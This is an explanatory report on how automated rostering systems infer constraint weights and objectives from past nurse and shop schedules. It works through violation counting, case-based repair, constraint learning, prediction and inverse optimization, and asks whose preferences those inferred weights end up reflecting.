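# Whose preferences an automated rostering system should learn from past schedules

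## How a roster is made and what the software optimizes

A roster, which retailers usually call a schedule, is a plan of who works which shift over the coming weeks. Hospitals, care homes, restaurants and shops all make rosters. Rostering systems are programs that propose or decide the roster. They search the possible assignments for one that obeys certain rules and scores best on a formula called the objective. One way to get the objective is to infer it from rosters that managers made in the past. Those rosters reflect how managers weighed wages and staffing levels against workers' time, and software that imitates them will make the same trade-offs.

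Suppose a hospital has three years of rosters that one head nurse made for one ward, and wants software to make the next one. The Friday night shift is almost always full and often includes nurses who had asked for that Friday off. A program that learned from these rosters would fill Friday nights the same way. But the assignments would look the same whether the head nurse refused those requests out of a belief that full cover matters more than a free evening, because the hospital employed too few nurses to grant them, or because some nurses complain less than others.

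In this report, "scheduler" means the person who makes or approves the roster, here the head nurse, not the software. A scheduler wants enough people on the ward, a draft that does not take all day to write, and few arguments afterwards. The nurses want their requests granted and a fair share of the bad shifts. *Integrating Nurse Preferences Into AI-Based Scheduling Systems* (Sariyar, 2025) reports on focus groups with 21 nurses, supervisors and temporary staff in Switzerland. Of these participants, 18 stressed fairness and a say in the roster, and 16 wanted flexibility, such as swapping shifts or scheduling themselves. Stable weekends also mattered to many of them.

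The hospital, as employer, wants to cover its shifts at an acceptable wage cost and avoid problems with labour law. Patients want a nurse with the right skills to come when they ring, just as shop customers want somebody at the till. Patients and customers don't submit rostering requests, so the roster reflects their interests only through the number of staff somebody decided each shift needs.

Most rostering models from the 1950s to the 1970s were designed to find any workable roster or the smallest workforce that could cover the shifts, according to *Shift rostering using decomposition* (van der Veen, Hans and colleagues, 2012). Researchers began including employees' preferences in the 1980s.

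### From workload to shifts

According to van der Veen and colleagues, an organisation first predicts its workload and works out how many people it needs at each time of each day. It then designs shifts that meet those needs efficiently, and finally makes the roster by assigning people to the shifts. Skills complicate this last step because a shift may need one nurse who can lead and three others who don't have to be able to, and a trainee cannot fill either role.

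Each step limits the next. A hospital that budgets for four nurses on a shift where five would leave some slack has settled much of the conflict over free weekends before the head nurse starts the roster.

### Constraints, weights and the objective

A hard constraint is a rule that every acceptable roster must obey. Many come from labour law and labour agreements, such as a minimum rest between two shifts or a limit on the number of weekends worked. Others are practical: nobody can work while on leave. A soft constraint is a rule that the software may break at a penalty, and its weight is the number that fixes how much breaking it counts. (Fair-workweek laws, which some US cities and states have passed, attach extra pay to late schedule changes, so to the software they look more like a price than a prohibition.)

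The usual objective is a weighted sum:

*P*(*x*) = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ · *v*ᵢ(*x*)

Here *x* is a roster, *v*ᵢ(*x*) is the amount by which it violates soft constraint *i* (for example, the number of refused requests or excess working days), and *w*ᵢ is the weight of that constraint. The software looks for the roster with the smallest total penalty *P* among those that break no hard constraint. Some systems add wage costs to the same sum. Only the ratios between the weights matter, because doubling all of them doubles every total and doesn't change which roster has the smallest one.

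The Second International Nurse Rostering Competition, held in 2014 and 2015, shows what such weights look like. Research teams entered programs that had to roster between 30 and 120 nurses over four or eight weeks. *Second International Nurse Rostering Competition (INRC-II)* (Ceschia, Dang and colleagues, 2018) sets out the rules, which contain four hard constraints. A nurse works at most one shift a day, every shift has its minimum staff, nobody works a forbidden sequence such as a late shift followed by an early one, and whoever fills a role has the skill for it. Breaking any other rule adds penalty points to the roster. The penalties for a sample four-week roster in the rules total 1,695 points.

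| Soft constraint | Points per unit | Points in the sample roster |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse missing below the optimal number | 30 | 240 |
| Request not to work a shift, refused | 10 | 70 |
| Day too many or too few in a run of working days (or of one shift type) | 30 (15) | 465 |
| Day too many or too few in a run of days off | 30 | 330 |
| Half a weekend worked by a nurse who should work both days or neither | 30 | 60 |
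| Shift above or below the contract's total | 20 | 320 |
| Weekend worked beyond the contract's maximum | 30 | 210 |

One missing nurse therefore weighs as much as three refused requests. For example, a Friday late shift might have an optimal staff of four and a minimum of three. Three nurses are already on it, and the only other nurse with the right skill has asked for the evening off. Granting the request leaves a gap, which carries a penalty of 30 points, while refusing it carries a penalty of 10, so the software refuses. If filling the gap took a reshuffle that broke three requests, the two rosters would tie, and if it broke four, the software would leave the gap. If each refused request carried a penalty of 40, the software would leave the gap to grant even one, although the staff and patients would be the same. This trade-off applies only above the minimum. Minimum staffing is a hard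 constraint, so the software can't go below three nurses, however many requests that would grant.

The organisers needed fixed numbers to rank the entries, and many other sets would have worked. Nobody derived the three-to-one ratio from a study of how a refused request affects a nurse or how an understaffed shift affects a patient. A ward that adopted these numbers would also adopt some assumptions that are easy to miss. The competition's data records the nurse, day and shift for each request but not how much it matters, so a request made for a wedding counts the same as one made for a haircut. Refusing one nurse ten times adds 100 penalty points, the same as refusing ten nurses once each.

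The University of Yamanashi Hospital in Japan, which has about 760 nurses, is trying a different approach in six wards. *The ASP-based Nurse Scheduling System at the University of Yamanashi Hospital* (Nabeshima, Banbara and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that treats nurses' requests mainly as hard constraints. It must normally grant requests that the competition's rules would let it refuse for a 10-point penalty. Each ward also ranks its soft constraints instead of adding their penalties into one total. The software minimizes the highest-ranked penalty before it considers the next, so it never accepts a worse result on one penalty to improve a lower-ranked one.

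The two schemes also measure violations differently. In the competition, one nurse working two shifts over the contract's limit incurs the same penalty as two nurses each working one over. The Yamanashi scheme favors spreading the burden because it squares the distance from a desired limit. One nurse working two shifts over adds four to the penalty, while two nurses each working one over add two in total.

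An objective without weights still involves a judgement about how much each constraint matters. *A Study on Constraint Extraction and Exception Exclusion in Care Worker Scheduling* (Suenaga, Furuta and Ono, 2025) defines an objective for care facilities that counts broken soft constraints. This gives each one a weight of one, so a refused day off counts the same as an unequal share of night shifts.

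Illness, training and business trips often leave a Yamanashi ward with no roster that satisfies every hard constraint, and the system can then relax those constraints to produce one. Nabeshima and colleagues partly blame head nurses who set "idealistic" staffing requirements. Somebody decides which rules the software may relax in these cases, and in what order.

### Where an objective comes from

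An organisation can set the objective by hand, infer it from past rosters, or ask the people the roster affects. Most projects combine these methods, though each draws on different people's judgement.

At Yamanashi, the developers set the objective by hand. They showed head nurses a typical model for Japanese hospitals and corrected it on their advice. They then generated rosters for obstetrics and gynaecology, where the requirements are especially strict, and asked its head nurse which parts were unacceptable or looked unnatural. They repeated this every four weeks for about a year. They still call the model incomplete, because some of what a head nurse knows about a ward emerges only when a draft roster contains a mistake.

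At a children's hospital in Israel, the chief residents, senior trainee doctors who make the on-call roster, programmed a new system by hand with hard and soft constraints, including rules for sharing calls evenly and avoiding tiring sequences. *Evaluation of an AI-Based Constraint-Optimization Scheduler to Optimize On-Call Schedule Equity* (Gilad, 2026) compared the year before the change with the year after. The share of monthly individual rosters with more than six night calls fell from 16.6% to 3.9%. The average number of calls per doctor rose from 4.04 to 4.50 a month, so the gain came from how the calls were spread. Because this was a before-and-after comparison at one hospital, and chief residents corrected the drafts in both years, the gain can't be attributed entirely to the software. Still, the improvements were in things the chief residents had written into the objective. A program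 trained to imitate the hospital's 2024 rosters would have had the overloaded months among its examples.

Sariyar used the Swiss focus groups to ask the people affected, before testing a first mathematical model in a hospital unit with 35 staff. Such answers are hard to translate into a model because people who want fairness rarely say how many refused requests they would accept for it, and a nurse and a supervisor may mean different things by "fairness".

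The remaining way is to treat past rosters as demonstrations of good decisions and infer the rules and weights that would have produced them, which gives a learned objective. Software developers did something like this informally before they had algorithms for it. Van der Veen and colleagues, three of whom worked for the rostering supplier ORTEC, noticed that many planners fill the weekend shifts first. They took this as a sign that planners rank weekend preferences above others, and designed their own method to fill weekends first too.

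Learning from past rosters is attractive mostly because it saves time. A roster for a care facility typically takes an entire workday, according to Suenaga and colleagues. A nurse writing in the American Nurses Association's *Innovation in Nurse Scheduling* needed more than a 12-hour shift to plan 28 days for about 50 colleagues. Setting up software by hand initially adds to this work. Conditions differ so much between care facilities that developers must interview each manager at length, and Suenaga and colleagues blame that burden for how few facilities have adopted rostering systems. Existing rosters can be read without taking any of the manager's time. They may also contain habits that a head nurse would not think to mention.

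Past rosters also include those made in emergencies. When a facility is short of staff, its manager assigns long runs of shifts that everyone would rather avoid, and a program that learns from every past roster will treat those runs as normal. Suenaga and colleagues therefore leave understaffed days out of the training examples.

The arithmetic is similar for shops, except that a chain may have hundreds of managers to interview. Legion, a US supplier of workforce software, quotes a hospitality customer as saying its managers used to spend around seven hours a week making and maintaining schedules.

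### What current products claim to learn from

Several suppliers now advertise learning of this kind. Their marketing is evidence of what they claim and of little else.

In 2026 Legion says that its AI "continuously learns from every accepted edit". Its *Automated Scheduling* page lists preferences, changes in compliance rules and managers' edits as what the AI learns from. The product also lets employees accept or decline late changes to their shifts, but Legion does not list those answers among the things it learns from. As managers edit, the software shows them a Schedule Score, a running measure of how each edit affects the quality of the schedule. An edit that a manager makes with the score in mind partly reflects the objective already in the software, so an AI that learns from that edit is partly learning an objective it already has.

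Homebase sells to small businesses such as cafés and shops. Its *AI Employee Scheduling Software* page, also current in 2026, advertises a draft based on previous weeks, updated availability and approved time off, with recommendations that improve the more a manager schedules. One screenshot shows a draft based on the week of April 20–26, with three shifts reassigned because of approved time off. This is closer to copying last month's roster with corrections than to inferring weights, but under either method, whoever got the worst shifts in April gets them again. 7shifts, which supplies restaurants, says its software learns from scheduling habits, pairings of team members and shift lengths, among other things.

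QGenda advertises AI for hospitals that "learns what success looks like for your organization" from historical patterns and current demand, though success for the organisation may or may not include giving a nurse a free weekend. According to a QGenda brochure, the scheduling algorithm learns from previous activity and gets better at predicting the best schedule from prior rules, schedules and preferences.

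Other products use machine learning only at an earlier stage. Workday's *Workforce Scheduling Management Software* page describes it as a tool for forecasting demand. In-House Health, a company that worked with the Israeli hospital group Assuta, predicts the clinical workload of each unit, according to a promotional article, Becker's Hospital Review's *Improving productivity and reducing burnout with AI nurse schedule automation*. Such a forecast can be wrong about how many patients will come, but it doesn't determine how many requests should be refused to fill a shift. In Shiftbase, the user controls that trade-off by picking an optimisation goal, and can change the goal to see a different proposal.

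None of these suppliers has published a test of whether its learned schedules serve workers as well as managers. Research is not much further along. Gilad notes that some health-care systems have begun to learn soft constraints or preferences from past schedules and pass them to a solver, but that nobody has fully validated their effect in practice.

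## Learning rules and weights from past nurse rosters

Researchers have tried to learn four things from past nurse rosters: how much each known rule matters, how a scheduler repairs a faulty draft, what the rules are, and who will work which shift. The methods need different data, and each leaves part of the objective for a person to set.

### Weights from counting violations

The simplest method takes an existing list of rules and estimates only their weights. *Automatic Constraint Weight Extraction for Nurse Rostering*, by Mihaylov, Smet and Vanden Berghe, describes a Belgian hospital ward whose head nurses had to weight 50 constraints while training on new rostering software. The head nurses were experienced at making rosters but found it difficult to set such abstract numbers, and they used only six values: 1, 200, 500, 750, 1,000 and 1,500. They often changed the rosters that the software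 made with these weights, and preferred the changed versions even though those had higher penalties. If the weights had matched their priorities, the rosters they preferred would have had lower penalties.

The researchers then examined 36 monthly rosters that the ward had made by hand over three years. These rosters broke some highly weighted rules more often, and by larger amounts, than rules with low weights. So the researchers replaced each weight with one proportional to the share of occasions on which the rosters had respected the rule:

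*w* = (*n* − *v*) / *n*

Here *n* is the number of occasions on which the rule applied and *v* is the number of times the rosters broke it.

Suppose a ward has its own rule about rest between shifts, stricter than the law requires. Its past rosters contain 1,000 occasions when the rule applied and respect it on 950 of them, so the rest rule gets a weight of 0.95. In the same rosters, nurses asked for a weekend off 60 times and got it 30 times, so weekend requests get 0.50. The software will now refuse one request to prevent one breach of the rest rule, because 0.50 is less than 0.95. It will also breach the rest rule if that lets it grant two requests, because two refusals add 1.00 to the penalty. The head nurse may never have made that exchange, and might object to it. The formula counts each rule separately, so the result doesn't depend on which rules the head nurse gave up for the sake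 of which others. (Inverse optimization, the subject of the next section, does compare the chosen roster with the alternatives.)

The weight also depends on what counts as an occasion. If a nurse can only miss the required rest after a late shift, and just 200 of the 1,000 occasions followed one, *n* could reasonably be 200. The same 50 breaches would then give the rest rule a weight of 0.75.

Mihaylov and colleagues acknowledge the most serious difficulty, which is that a ward may often break a rule because it is hard or even impossible to satisfy, not because it matters little. In the example, the head nurse may have refused 30 weekend requests because the ward had too few nurses, and regretted every refusal. Smet's dissertation, *Nurse rostering* (2015), which sets out the method in full, adds the opposite case, in which a ward nearly always follows a rule because it is easy to satisfy.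 Smet still gives often-broken rules a low weight, partly because a high one could make the software waste computing time on violations it cannot remove. That reason is sensible while the ward is short of staff, but if the hospital then hires two more nurses, the weight stays at 0.50 even though the head nurse can now grant most of the requests.

To test the extracted weights, Mihaylov and colleagues had software generate 36 rosters with them and another 36 with the head nurses' weights. They scored all the rosters using the head nurses' weights. The rosters built with the extracted weights had a total penalty on average 20% lower than the handmade rosters. They also respected and broke much the same rules as the handmade rosters, unlike the rosters built with the head nurses' weights.

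The 20% improvement is weak evidence that the extracted weights are better. A program can compare far more rosters than a person can, so it will often find one with fewer violations under any reasonable weights. The researchers also measured the improvement using weights they had just found to be a poor guide to the ward's priorities. They write that an expert would still have to judge whether the new rosters were better.

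*Facilitating the transition from manual to automated nurse rostering* (Mihaylov, Smet and colleagues, 2016) also reports two larger case studies and a test with practitioners, which Smet's dissertation describes in detail. The retrospective study used three years of monthly rosters from the reception ward of a hospital in northern Limburg, with 100 soft constraints. Rosters generated with the extracted weights again matched the violations in the handmade rosters much more closely than rosters generated with the head nurse's own weights. Smet concludes that the method captured the head nurse's real preferences better than the head nurse could state them. This conclusion depends on the initial assumption that the department and its staff were satisfied with the past rosters. Without that assumption, the result shows only that the software reproduced the ward's habits.

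The prospective study took place in four wards of another Belgian hospital, AZ Jan Portaels, which had recently bought the same software. These wards had far fewer constraints, between 13 and 19 each. One set of generated rosters used the head nurse's own weights and the other used the extracted weights. This time, neither set had a pattern of violations similar to that of the handmade rosters. The head nurse of each ward then scored printed rosters of all three kinds from 1 to 10 without knowing which kind each was. In all four wards the handmade rosters got the lowest scores, and the two generated sets scored about the same. Extracting the weights would therefore have saved these head nurses much trial and error, but it didn't clearly give them better rosters than their own weights did.

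The method depends on the handmade rosters having been satisfactory, so their low scores are a problem for it. Smet's explanation is that the head nurses had made them under exceptional conditions, such as different staffing requirements or absences, and then judged every roster by the usual rules. If so, the software took its weights from rosters made under different rules from those it later applied. Mihaylov and colleagues accept that the method is reliable only when there are no temporary disturbances or drastic changes. The four people who scored the rosters were all head nurses, so the test did not show what the nurses who would have worked them thought.

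Smet reports that a commercial rostering package, Tobania's Plan@SAGA, includes the method, and that hospitals in Belgium, France, the Netherlands and Luxembourg were using the software by 2015. The dissertation also proposes updating the weights from recent rosters and the changes that schedulers make to them. This could make a low weight fall further. If the software in the example grants only 24 of the next 60 weekend requests, and a busy head nurse lets the roster stand, an update based on that period's 40% share would lower the weight from 0.50 to 0.40. Smet states that extracted weights can only produce rosters that conform to past ones, not rosters that people would like better.

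### Reusing a scheduler's repairs

A head nurse may deal with the same gap differently on a quiet Tuesday than in a week when three people are ill, but a rule's weight stays the same. Beddoe and Petrovic (2006), in *Selecting and weighting features using a genetic algorithm*, stored individual decisions instead of estimating weights for the rules. They used case-based reasoning, which solves a new problem by finding the most similar old one and adapting its solution. They worked with rosters and nurses from the eye ward of the Queen's Medical Centre in Nottingham, UK.

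Each stored case contains a broken rule, the change the expert made to repair it, and a set of features describing the roster at the time. When a new draft breaks a rule, the program selects the cases in which the same kind of rule was broken, finds the one whose features are nearest to the present situation, and adapts its repair. For example, a late shift might lack a registered nurse while the early shift has one to spare. If the expert filled such a gap in the nearest case by moving somebody from the early shift, the program will propose a similar move. It would propose a different repair if the nearest case came from a day when the early shift was short too.

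The program must use the features that matter for this comparison. To find them, Beddoe and Petrovic used a genetic algorithm, which tries many combinations of features and weights and keeps recombining the ones that work best. Unlike penalties, these weights set how much each feature counts when the program checks whether two situations are alike.

The researchers trained the program over two months on rosters with 12 constraints, such as having four qualified nurses on every early shift. To measure accuracy, they removed one case at a time, let the program find the nearest remaining case, and checked whether its repair matched the one the expert had made. Selecting and weighting the features improved accuracy significantly and reduced the number of features the program had to store. But accuracy here means agreement with the expert. If the expert usually filled gaps by moving the nurse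 least likely to complain, the program would count as accurate whenever it proposed the same. Beddoe and Petrovic consider it an advantage that they can tune the program to the "decision making style" of whoever trained it, but a nurse on the ward might disagree.

The method also needs data that most roster archives don't contain. A finished roster shows who worked, but not which rule the first draft broke or what the scheduler changed to fix it, so somebody has to record the repairs as they happen.

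Repairs can also interfere with one another. Moving a nurse to fill Monday's gap may use up the only person who could have filled Tuesday's. Beddoe, Petrovic and Li (2009), in *A hybrid metaheuristic case-based reasoning system for nurse rostering*, found that the order of repairs can greatly affect the roster's quality, and added a search for good orders. Such a search needs a way to score the finished rosters, so somebody still has to decide how much each violation counts.

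### Learning the rules themselves

Counting violations and storing repairs both assume that somebody has already listed the rules. Kumar, Teso and De Raedt (2018), in *Automating Personnel Rostering by Learning Constraints Using Tensors*, tried to learn the rules as well. A tensor is a table with any number of dimensions. Their program, COUNT-OR, turns a roster into a tensor *X* with three: nurses, days and shifts. The entry *X*[*i*, *d*, *s*] is 1 if nurse *i* works shift *s* on day *d*, and 0 otherwise. Their sample roster is small enough to check by hand:

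| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse 1 | Shift 1 | Shift 2 | Shift 2 |
| Nurse 2 | Shift 2 | Shift 1 | Shift 3 |
| Nurse 3 | Shift 3 | Off | Shift 1 |
| Nurse 4 | Shift 3 | Shift 3 | Shift 1 |

The program adds up the entries in many different ways, for instance to get the number of nurses at work each day, the number of days each nurse works, or the longest run of working days. For each of these quantities it finds the smallest and largest value in the examples and makes them the limits:

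min *Z* ≤ *Z* ≤ max *Z*

If *Z* is the number of nurses at work on a day, its values here are 4, 3 and 4, so the program learns that at least three nurses must work every day. It drops the upper limit of four, since the ward only has four nurses. If *Z* is the number of days a nurse works, the values are 3, 3, 2 and 3, and the program learns that everybody must work at least two days out of three. The roster doesn't show that anybody wanted such a rule. There may simply have been nobody who needed two days off that week.

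More examples reduce this problem. Kumar and colleagues took 11 constraints from the nurse rostering competition described in the previous section and had a solver generate 10,000 rosters that obeyed them. They did this for imaginary hospitals with 10, 31 and 49 nurses. COUNT-OR learned from some of the rosters, and the researchers checked its rules against the original ones. Every roster that the learned rules allowed also obeyed the original rules. With about 50 examples, the learned rules allowed roughly 90% of the valid rosters and wrongly excluded the rest. Learning from 50 examples took about six seconds.

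The perfect score in the first direction follows from the design of the test. The researchers used only constraints that COUNT-OR could express, and every example obeyed all of them. Limits learned from such examples may be too tight but can't be too loose. Real schedulers break rules. If one rostered a nurse for ten days in a row in an emergency, COUNT-OR would set the limit at ten days for everybody.

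Suenaga and colleagues, whose work on care facilities was discussed in the previous section, faced this problem in 48 months of real rosters from a nursing home in Kagoshima, Japan. They learned from 36 months and generated rosters for the other 12. Their program excludes days when fewer than 1.25 times the required number of staff were available, and sequences of shifts that occurred less than about once in seven months. It also excludes a worker's shifts for any month in which their requested leave exceeded half of their assigned days. These exclusions reduced the number of learned shift patterns for individual workers from 5,867 to 4,953, and the resulting rosters contained fewer overlong runs of day shifts.

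However, excluding the people who asked for the most leave probably removes the months when the manager's need for cover conflicted most with a worker's need for time off. The program then learns nothing from how the manager resolved those conflicts.

The program also begins by forbidding any sequence of shifts that nobody in the facility had worked before. A manager may have avoided a sequence because it was exhausting, or may never have thought of it. With this rule, the program found a workable roster for only five of the 12 test months. For the other seven it had to relax the rules, starting with the longest sequences.

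The generated rosters met every leave request, while the manager's rosters left an average of two a month unmet. This was the most obvious benefit for the workers, but it came from a rule that Suenaga and colleagues had added themselves, first as a hard constraint, rather than from learning.

Neither program learned weights. COUNT-OR produces limits that a roster either obeys or breaks, and Suenaga and colleagues decided by hand which of their learned rules should be hard and which soft. For four years, the research team had generated the Kagoshima facility's rosters and the manager had revised them, so some of the patterns in the data may have come from the team's software rather than the manager.

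### Predicting who will work

A system can also predict assignments directly, without learning the rules and weights. Ben Said and Mouhoub (2024), in *Machine Learning and Constraint Programming for Efficient Healthcare Scheduling*, tried several standard techniques on benchmark data cut down to five nurses. One technique looks for nurses who often work together and produces rules such as "if nurses 1 and 2 are working, nurse 5 is too". That pattern could exist because nurse 5 is training with them, because the three share a car, or by chance. Another technique, a naive Bayes classifier, predicts who will fill a shift from who fills the others. It was right in 11 cases out of 16.

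Ben Said and Mouhoub judged the other techniques by how closely the generated rosters matched the old ones, entry by entry. By this measure, a roster that shares weekends more fairly than before counts as less accurate. They acknowledge that it can be unclear which constraints a generated roster satisfies and which objectives it serves, so they propose a second approach with explicit rules.

The Dutch supplier ORTEC noticed that schedulers in hospitals with its software often ignored the built-in optimizer and made rosters by hand, perhaps because they cared about things that nobody had entered into the software. Van Weersel (2019), in *Preference learning*, a thesis written at ORTEC, had already found that people's scheduling preferences are hard to translate into soft constraints. Quak (2023), in *A novel hybrid machine learning metaheuristic approach to create nurse rosters*, used past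 planning data to predict who would work, then used a search program to turn the predictions into a workable roster. ORTEC built a prototype based partly on Quak's models, and Tjhay (2023), in *Using Machine Learning predictions in Operations Research techniques*, tested whether the prototype's predictions could replace the usual weighted objective.

The prototype learns from a Dutch hospital's past rosters to give a score between 0 and 1 to every possible assignment of a nurse to a day, evening or night duty. Tjhay's program then looks for the roster with the highest total score among those that obey the labour rules and fill every duty. ORTEC intends a high score to mean that the assignment will probably make both the planner and the nurse happy. If high scores did mean this, the hospital would no longer need weights, because maximizing the total would serve both sides.

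The prototype, however, learns to predict whether a nurse worked a duty. Most departments in this hospital make their rosters in three rounds. Nurses first enter their ideal schedules, including up to three preferences that the final roster must respect. They then swap or change shifts to fix overstaffed and understaffed duties, earning points for flexibility. Finally, a planner settles whatever is left. After publication, people fall ill and others take their shifts. The prototype therefore treats a night duty as an example of a good assignment whether the nurse chose it, accepted it to help out, had it imposed by the planner, or took it over from a sick colleague the same day.

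ORTEC could not separate the planner's choices from later unplanned changes, because the hospital's system overwrote the published roster whenever somebody changed it. Only the realized roster, the one people actually worked, was left, so Tjhay assumes that this roster is perfect and that the scores are correct. The Belgian researchers did have rosters from before such changes, because their reception ward had kept them.

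The results for April to June 2022 show that both assumptions can't hold. These are the average scores per assignment:

| Department | Realized roster | Roster built from the scores | Upper limit, ignoring the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Cardiology | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| Neurology | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.56 |

The program's rosters scored higher than the realized rosters in all three departments. They may have been better, or the scores may have measured quality incorrectly. The comparison can't show which, because it relies on those scores to measure quality.

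Tjhay also compared the rosters on six measures the hospital had chosen, such as single days off between working days and consecutive working weekends. The program's rosters did about as well as the realized ones, or better, on most measures, but clearly worse on one in each department. Intensive care had more single days off, while cardiology and neurology had more runs of over five duties. These measures are useful checks on workload, but they don't show whether a particular nurse would have been happy with a particular shift, and the study did not ask the nurses.

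Predictions alone also failed to capture the rules. When Tjhay gave every nurse the highest-scoring duty for each day, the cardiology roster had 121 split weekends, in which a nurse worked only the Saturday or only the Sunday. The actual roster had 26. Tjhay therefore added limits on split weekends and on uneven shares of evening and night duties, although the scores were already supposed to cover such wishes.

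Tjhay also set values by hand in another experiment, which planned the three departments together. Each day off for a flexible nurse, who can work in any department, added one point to the total score, and each day worked added nothing. A nurse lent to another department earned half the usual score, because Tjhay assumed that nurses dislike moving. The program then used 67% fewer shifts by flexible nurses, while the average score of the other assignments fell by a little over 4%. How good that trade-off is depends on the values Tjhay chose, and Tjhay leaves that judgment to hospitals.

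Past assignments can support a narrower reading of the score, as an estimate of how likely a nurse is to work a duty under the hospital's existing arrangements. That estimate helps find rosters that a planner will recognize as normal. To treat the score as a measure of happiness, ORTEC would need to know which assignments nurses wanted and which they merely accepted. Tjhay calls both the perfect roster and the perfect predictions unrealistic, and says the study used them because there was no alternative. The nurses' first-round schedules would have been better evidence of what they wanted, if the hospital had kept them.

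## Inferring a scheduler's tradeoffs by inverse optimization

A rostering program normally starts with an objective and searches for the best roster, which researchers call the forward problem. Inverse optimization reverses this by taking decisions as input and finding an objective, constraints or both that make those decisions exactly or approximately optimal (Chan, Mahmood and Zhu, 2021, *Inverse Optimization*). For a hospital ward, the input is the past rosters and the circumstances of each, such as the staffing requirement, leave and requests. The output is usually a set of weights for soft constraints that somebody has already listed.

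Unlike the violation-count weights in the previous section, these weights depend on what else the head nurse could have done. If nobody else with the right skill was free one Saturday, the head nurse couldn't grant a request for that day off in any acceptable roster, so refusing it doesn't lower the weight on requests. This works only if the data shows who was free.

### The price of a Saturday off

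Suppose Ana, a shop worker, asks for a Saturday off, and her manager can either pay for cover or refuse. The manager grants the request when cover costs $60 but refuses on another occasion when it costs $90. If the manager is consistent, granting the request is worth between $60 and $90 to the manager. Any weight in that range reproduces both decisions.

Now suppose Ana would have paid $150 to avoid working the Saturday. The calculation doesn't use this figure, so the inferred range would still be $60 to $90 if she would have paid $20 or $1,000, as long as the manager made the same decisions. Software that uses a weight of $75 will refuse her request when cover costs $100, which saves the shop $100 but leaves Ana with a loss she values at $150.

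The range can also be much wider. If every observed request would have cost $90 or more to cover, and the manager refused them all, the manager could value granting a request at anything from $0 to $90. A manager who places no value on time off would leave the same records as one who would have paid $85 to grant it. Shops where cover is always expensive produce only this kind of evidence, so rosters are least informative in the shops where workers have the most trouble getting time off.

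### Measuring how well the weights fit

Most managers are less consistent than this. Suppose Ana's manager also refuses a request when cover costs $70 and grants one when it costs $80. No single weight explains both decisions, so the method looks for the weight that comes closest. A common measure is the suboptimality loss, which is the cost of the observed roster minus the lowest cost available, with both costs calculated under the candidate weights:

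*L*ᵢ(*w*) = *P*(*x*ᵢ; *w*) − min *P*(*x*; *w*)

Here *x*ᵢ is the roster the manager chose on occasion *i*, *w* is the set of candidate weights, and *P* is the total of costs and penalties. The minimum is over every roster *x* that obeyed the hard constraints on that occasion. The loss can't be negative, and it is zero if the manager's roster was the best available under those weights.

In Ana's case, granting a request costs the price of cover and refusing it costs *w*. Three candidate weights give these losses:

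| Manager's decision | *w* = $50 | *w* = $75 | *w* = $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granted at $60 | $10 | $0 | $0 |
| Refused at $70 | $0 | $5 | $30 |
| Granted at $80 | $30 | $5 | $0 |
| Refused at $90 | $0 | $0 | $10 |
| Total | $40 | $10 | $40 |

Every weight from $70 to $80 gives a total of $10, the lowest possible. The two inconsistent decisions therefore narrow the best-fitting range, but they are also evidence that the manager doesn't follow a fixed weight. Reporting only the range would make the estimate look more certain than it is.

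An alternative measure is the decision loss, the difference between the predicted roster and the observed one. It is much harder to minimize because each predicted roster is the solution of an optimization problem. The two measures can give different results because two rosters may have almost the same objective value but give the Saturday off to different people.

The weights also need a fixed scale, because otherwise setting every weight and cost to zero would make all rosters tie and the loss zero. In Ana's case, the price of cover in dollars sets the scale. Where no cost is known, the analyst might set one weight to 1, but which weight they choose can change the answer. *Trade-off preservation in inverse multi-objective convex optimization* (2017) inferred weights from 24 historical treatments at a cancer centre. With one of the methods it tested, the results depended heavily on which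 goal set the scale, and that goal tended to receive most of the weight. A hospital could have the same problem if it fixed the weight of a missing nurse and inferred the weight of a refused request relative to it.

### The cutting-plane algorithm

Even a small ward has far too many possible rosters to compare each past roster with all of them. Holani, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *An inverse mixed-integer optimization framework for learning interpretable models*, use a cutting-plane algorithm, which builds up a short list of rival rosters instead:

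1. Find the weights that give the smallest total loss when the past rosters are compared only with the rivals found so far. At the start there are no rivals, so any permitted weights will do.
2. For each past roster, solve the forward problem with these weights. In other words, have ordinary rostering software make the best roster for the same circumstances.
3. If the software's roster costs less than the manager's by more than the loss already counted, add it to the list of rivals.
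4. Go back to the first step, and stop when no new rivals turn up.

Each rival cuts away, or at least penalizes, the weights under which it would beat the manager's choice.

Suppose the algorithm considers Ana's first two requests and starts with a weight of zero. Refusing then carries no penalty, so the software refuses even the request that cost $60 to cover. The manager granted that request, so the algorithm adds the refusal to its list of rivals, and the weight has to be at least $60 to avoid a loss. If the algorithm tries $60, the software can't improve on either of the manager's decisions, so the algorithm stops. If it had tried $200 instead, the software would have granted the request that cost $90 to cover, which the manager refused. That rival would have brought the weight down to $90 or less.

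The value the algorithm picks from the range depends on the regularization that Holani and colleagues add, a penalty on large weights that favours the smallest ones able to explain the manager's decisions. With a mild penalty, the value for Ana is $60. If the manager refused every request, it is zero. Regularization is a standard precaution against reading too much into data, but using it here means assuming that the manager cares as little about requests as the decisions allow.

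### A planner whose priorities are known

A real manager's true weights aren't available to check the result against, so Holani and colleagues invented a planner with known weights. The planner assigns five workers to ten periods of a day, with at most eight periods per worker and at least one worker in every period. The total requirement varies from 10 to 40 assignments. The planner weighs labour costs, a preferred pattern of staffing over the day, and Worker 1's wish not to work from the sixth period onward. Honouring that wish is worth 600 cost units to the planner when the requirement is 25 or less, and nothing when it is higher.

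The researchers then assumed an analyst who knows the labour costs and knows that some workers dislike late periods, but not which workers or when the planner stops accommodating them. The method recovered the general pattern but not the exact values, a discrepancy the researchers attribute to regularization. The planner's rosters were almost optimal under the learned objective, with an average suboptimality loss of 0.11%. The predicted assignments differed somewhat more from the real ones, with an average decision loss of 5.54%.

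The method recovered how much weight the planner gives Worker 1's wish to avoid late shifts, rather than how strongly Worker 1 holds it. The weight falls from 600 to zero when the requirement rises from 25 to 26, although nothing about Worker 1 changes. The planner could still honour the wish up to a requirement of 37, because the other four workers can fill 32 assignments and Worker 1 can fill five early ones. Anyone who took the learned weight for Worker 1's own preference would wrongly conclude that Worker 1 stops minding late shifts on busy days.

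### Leaving out a rule

In that test, the analyst's model included the right kind of rule. Holani and colleagues also tested the method without it, using a simulated firm that makes 15 products at three facilities. The firm's planner maximizes total return but never makes more than five products at one facility. When the model did allow for limits of this kind, the method gave total return a weight of 48.80 and two irrelevant measures 1.00 each. It also put large weights on the five-product limit at all three facilities.

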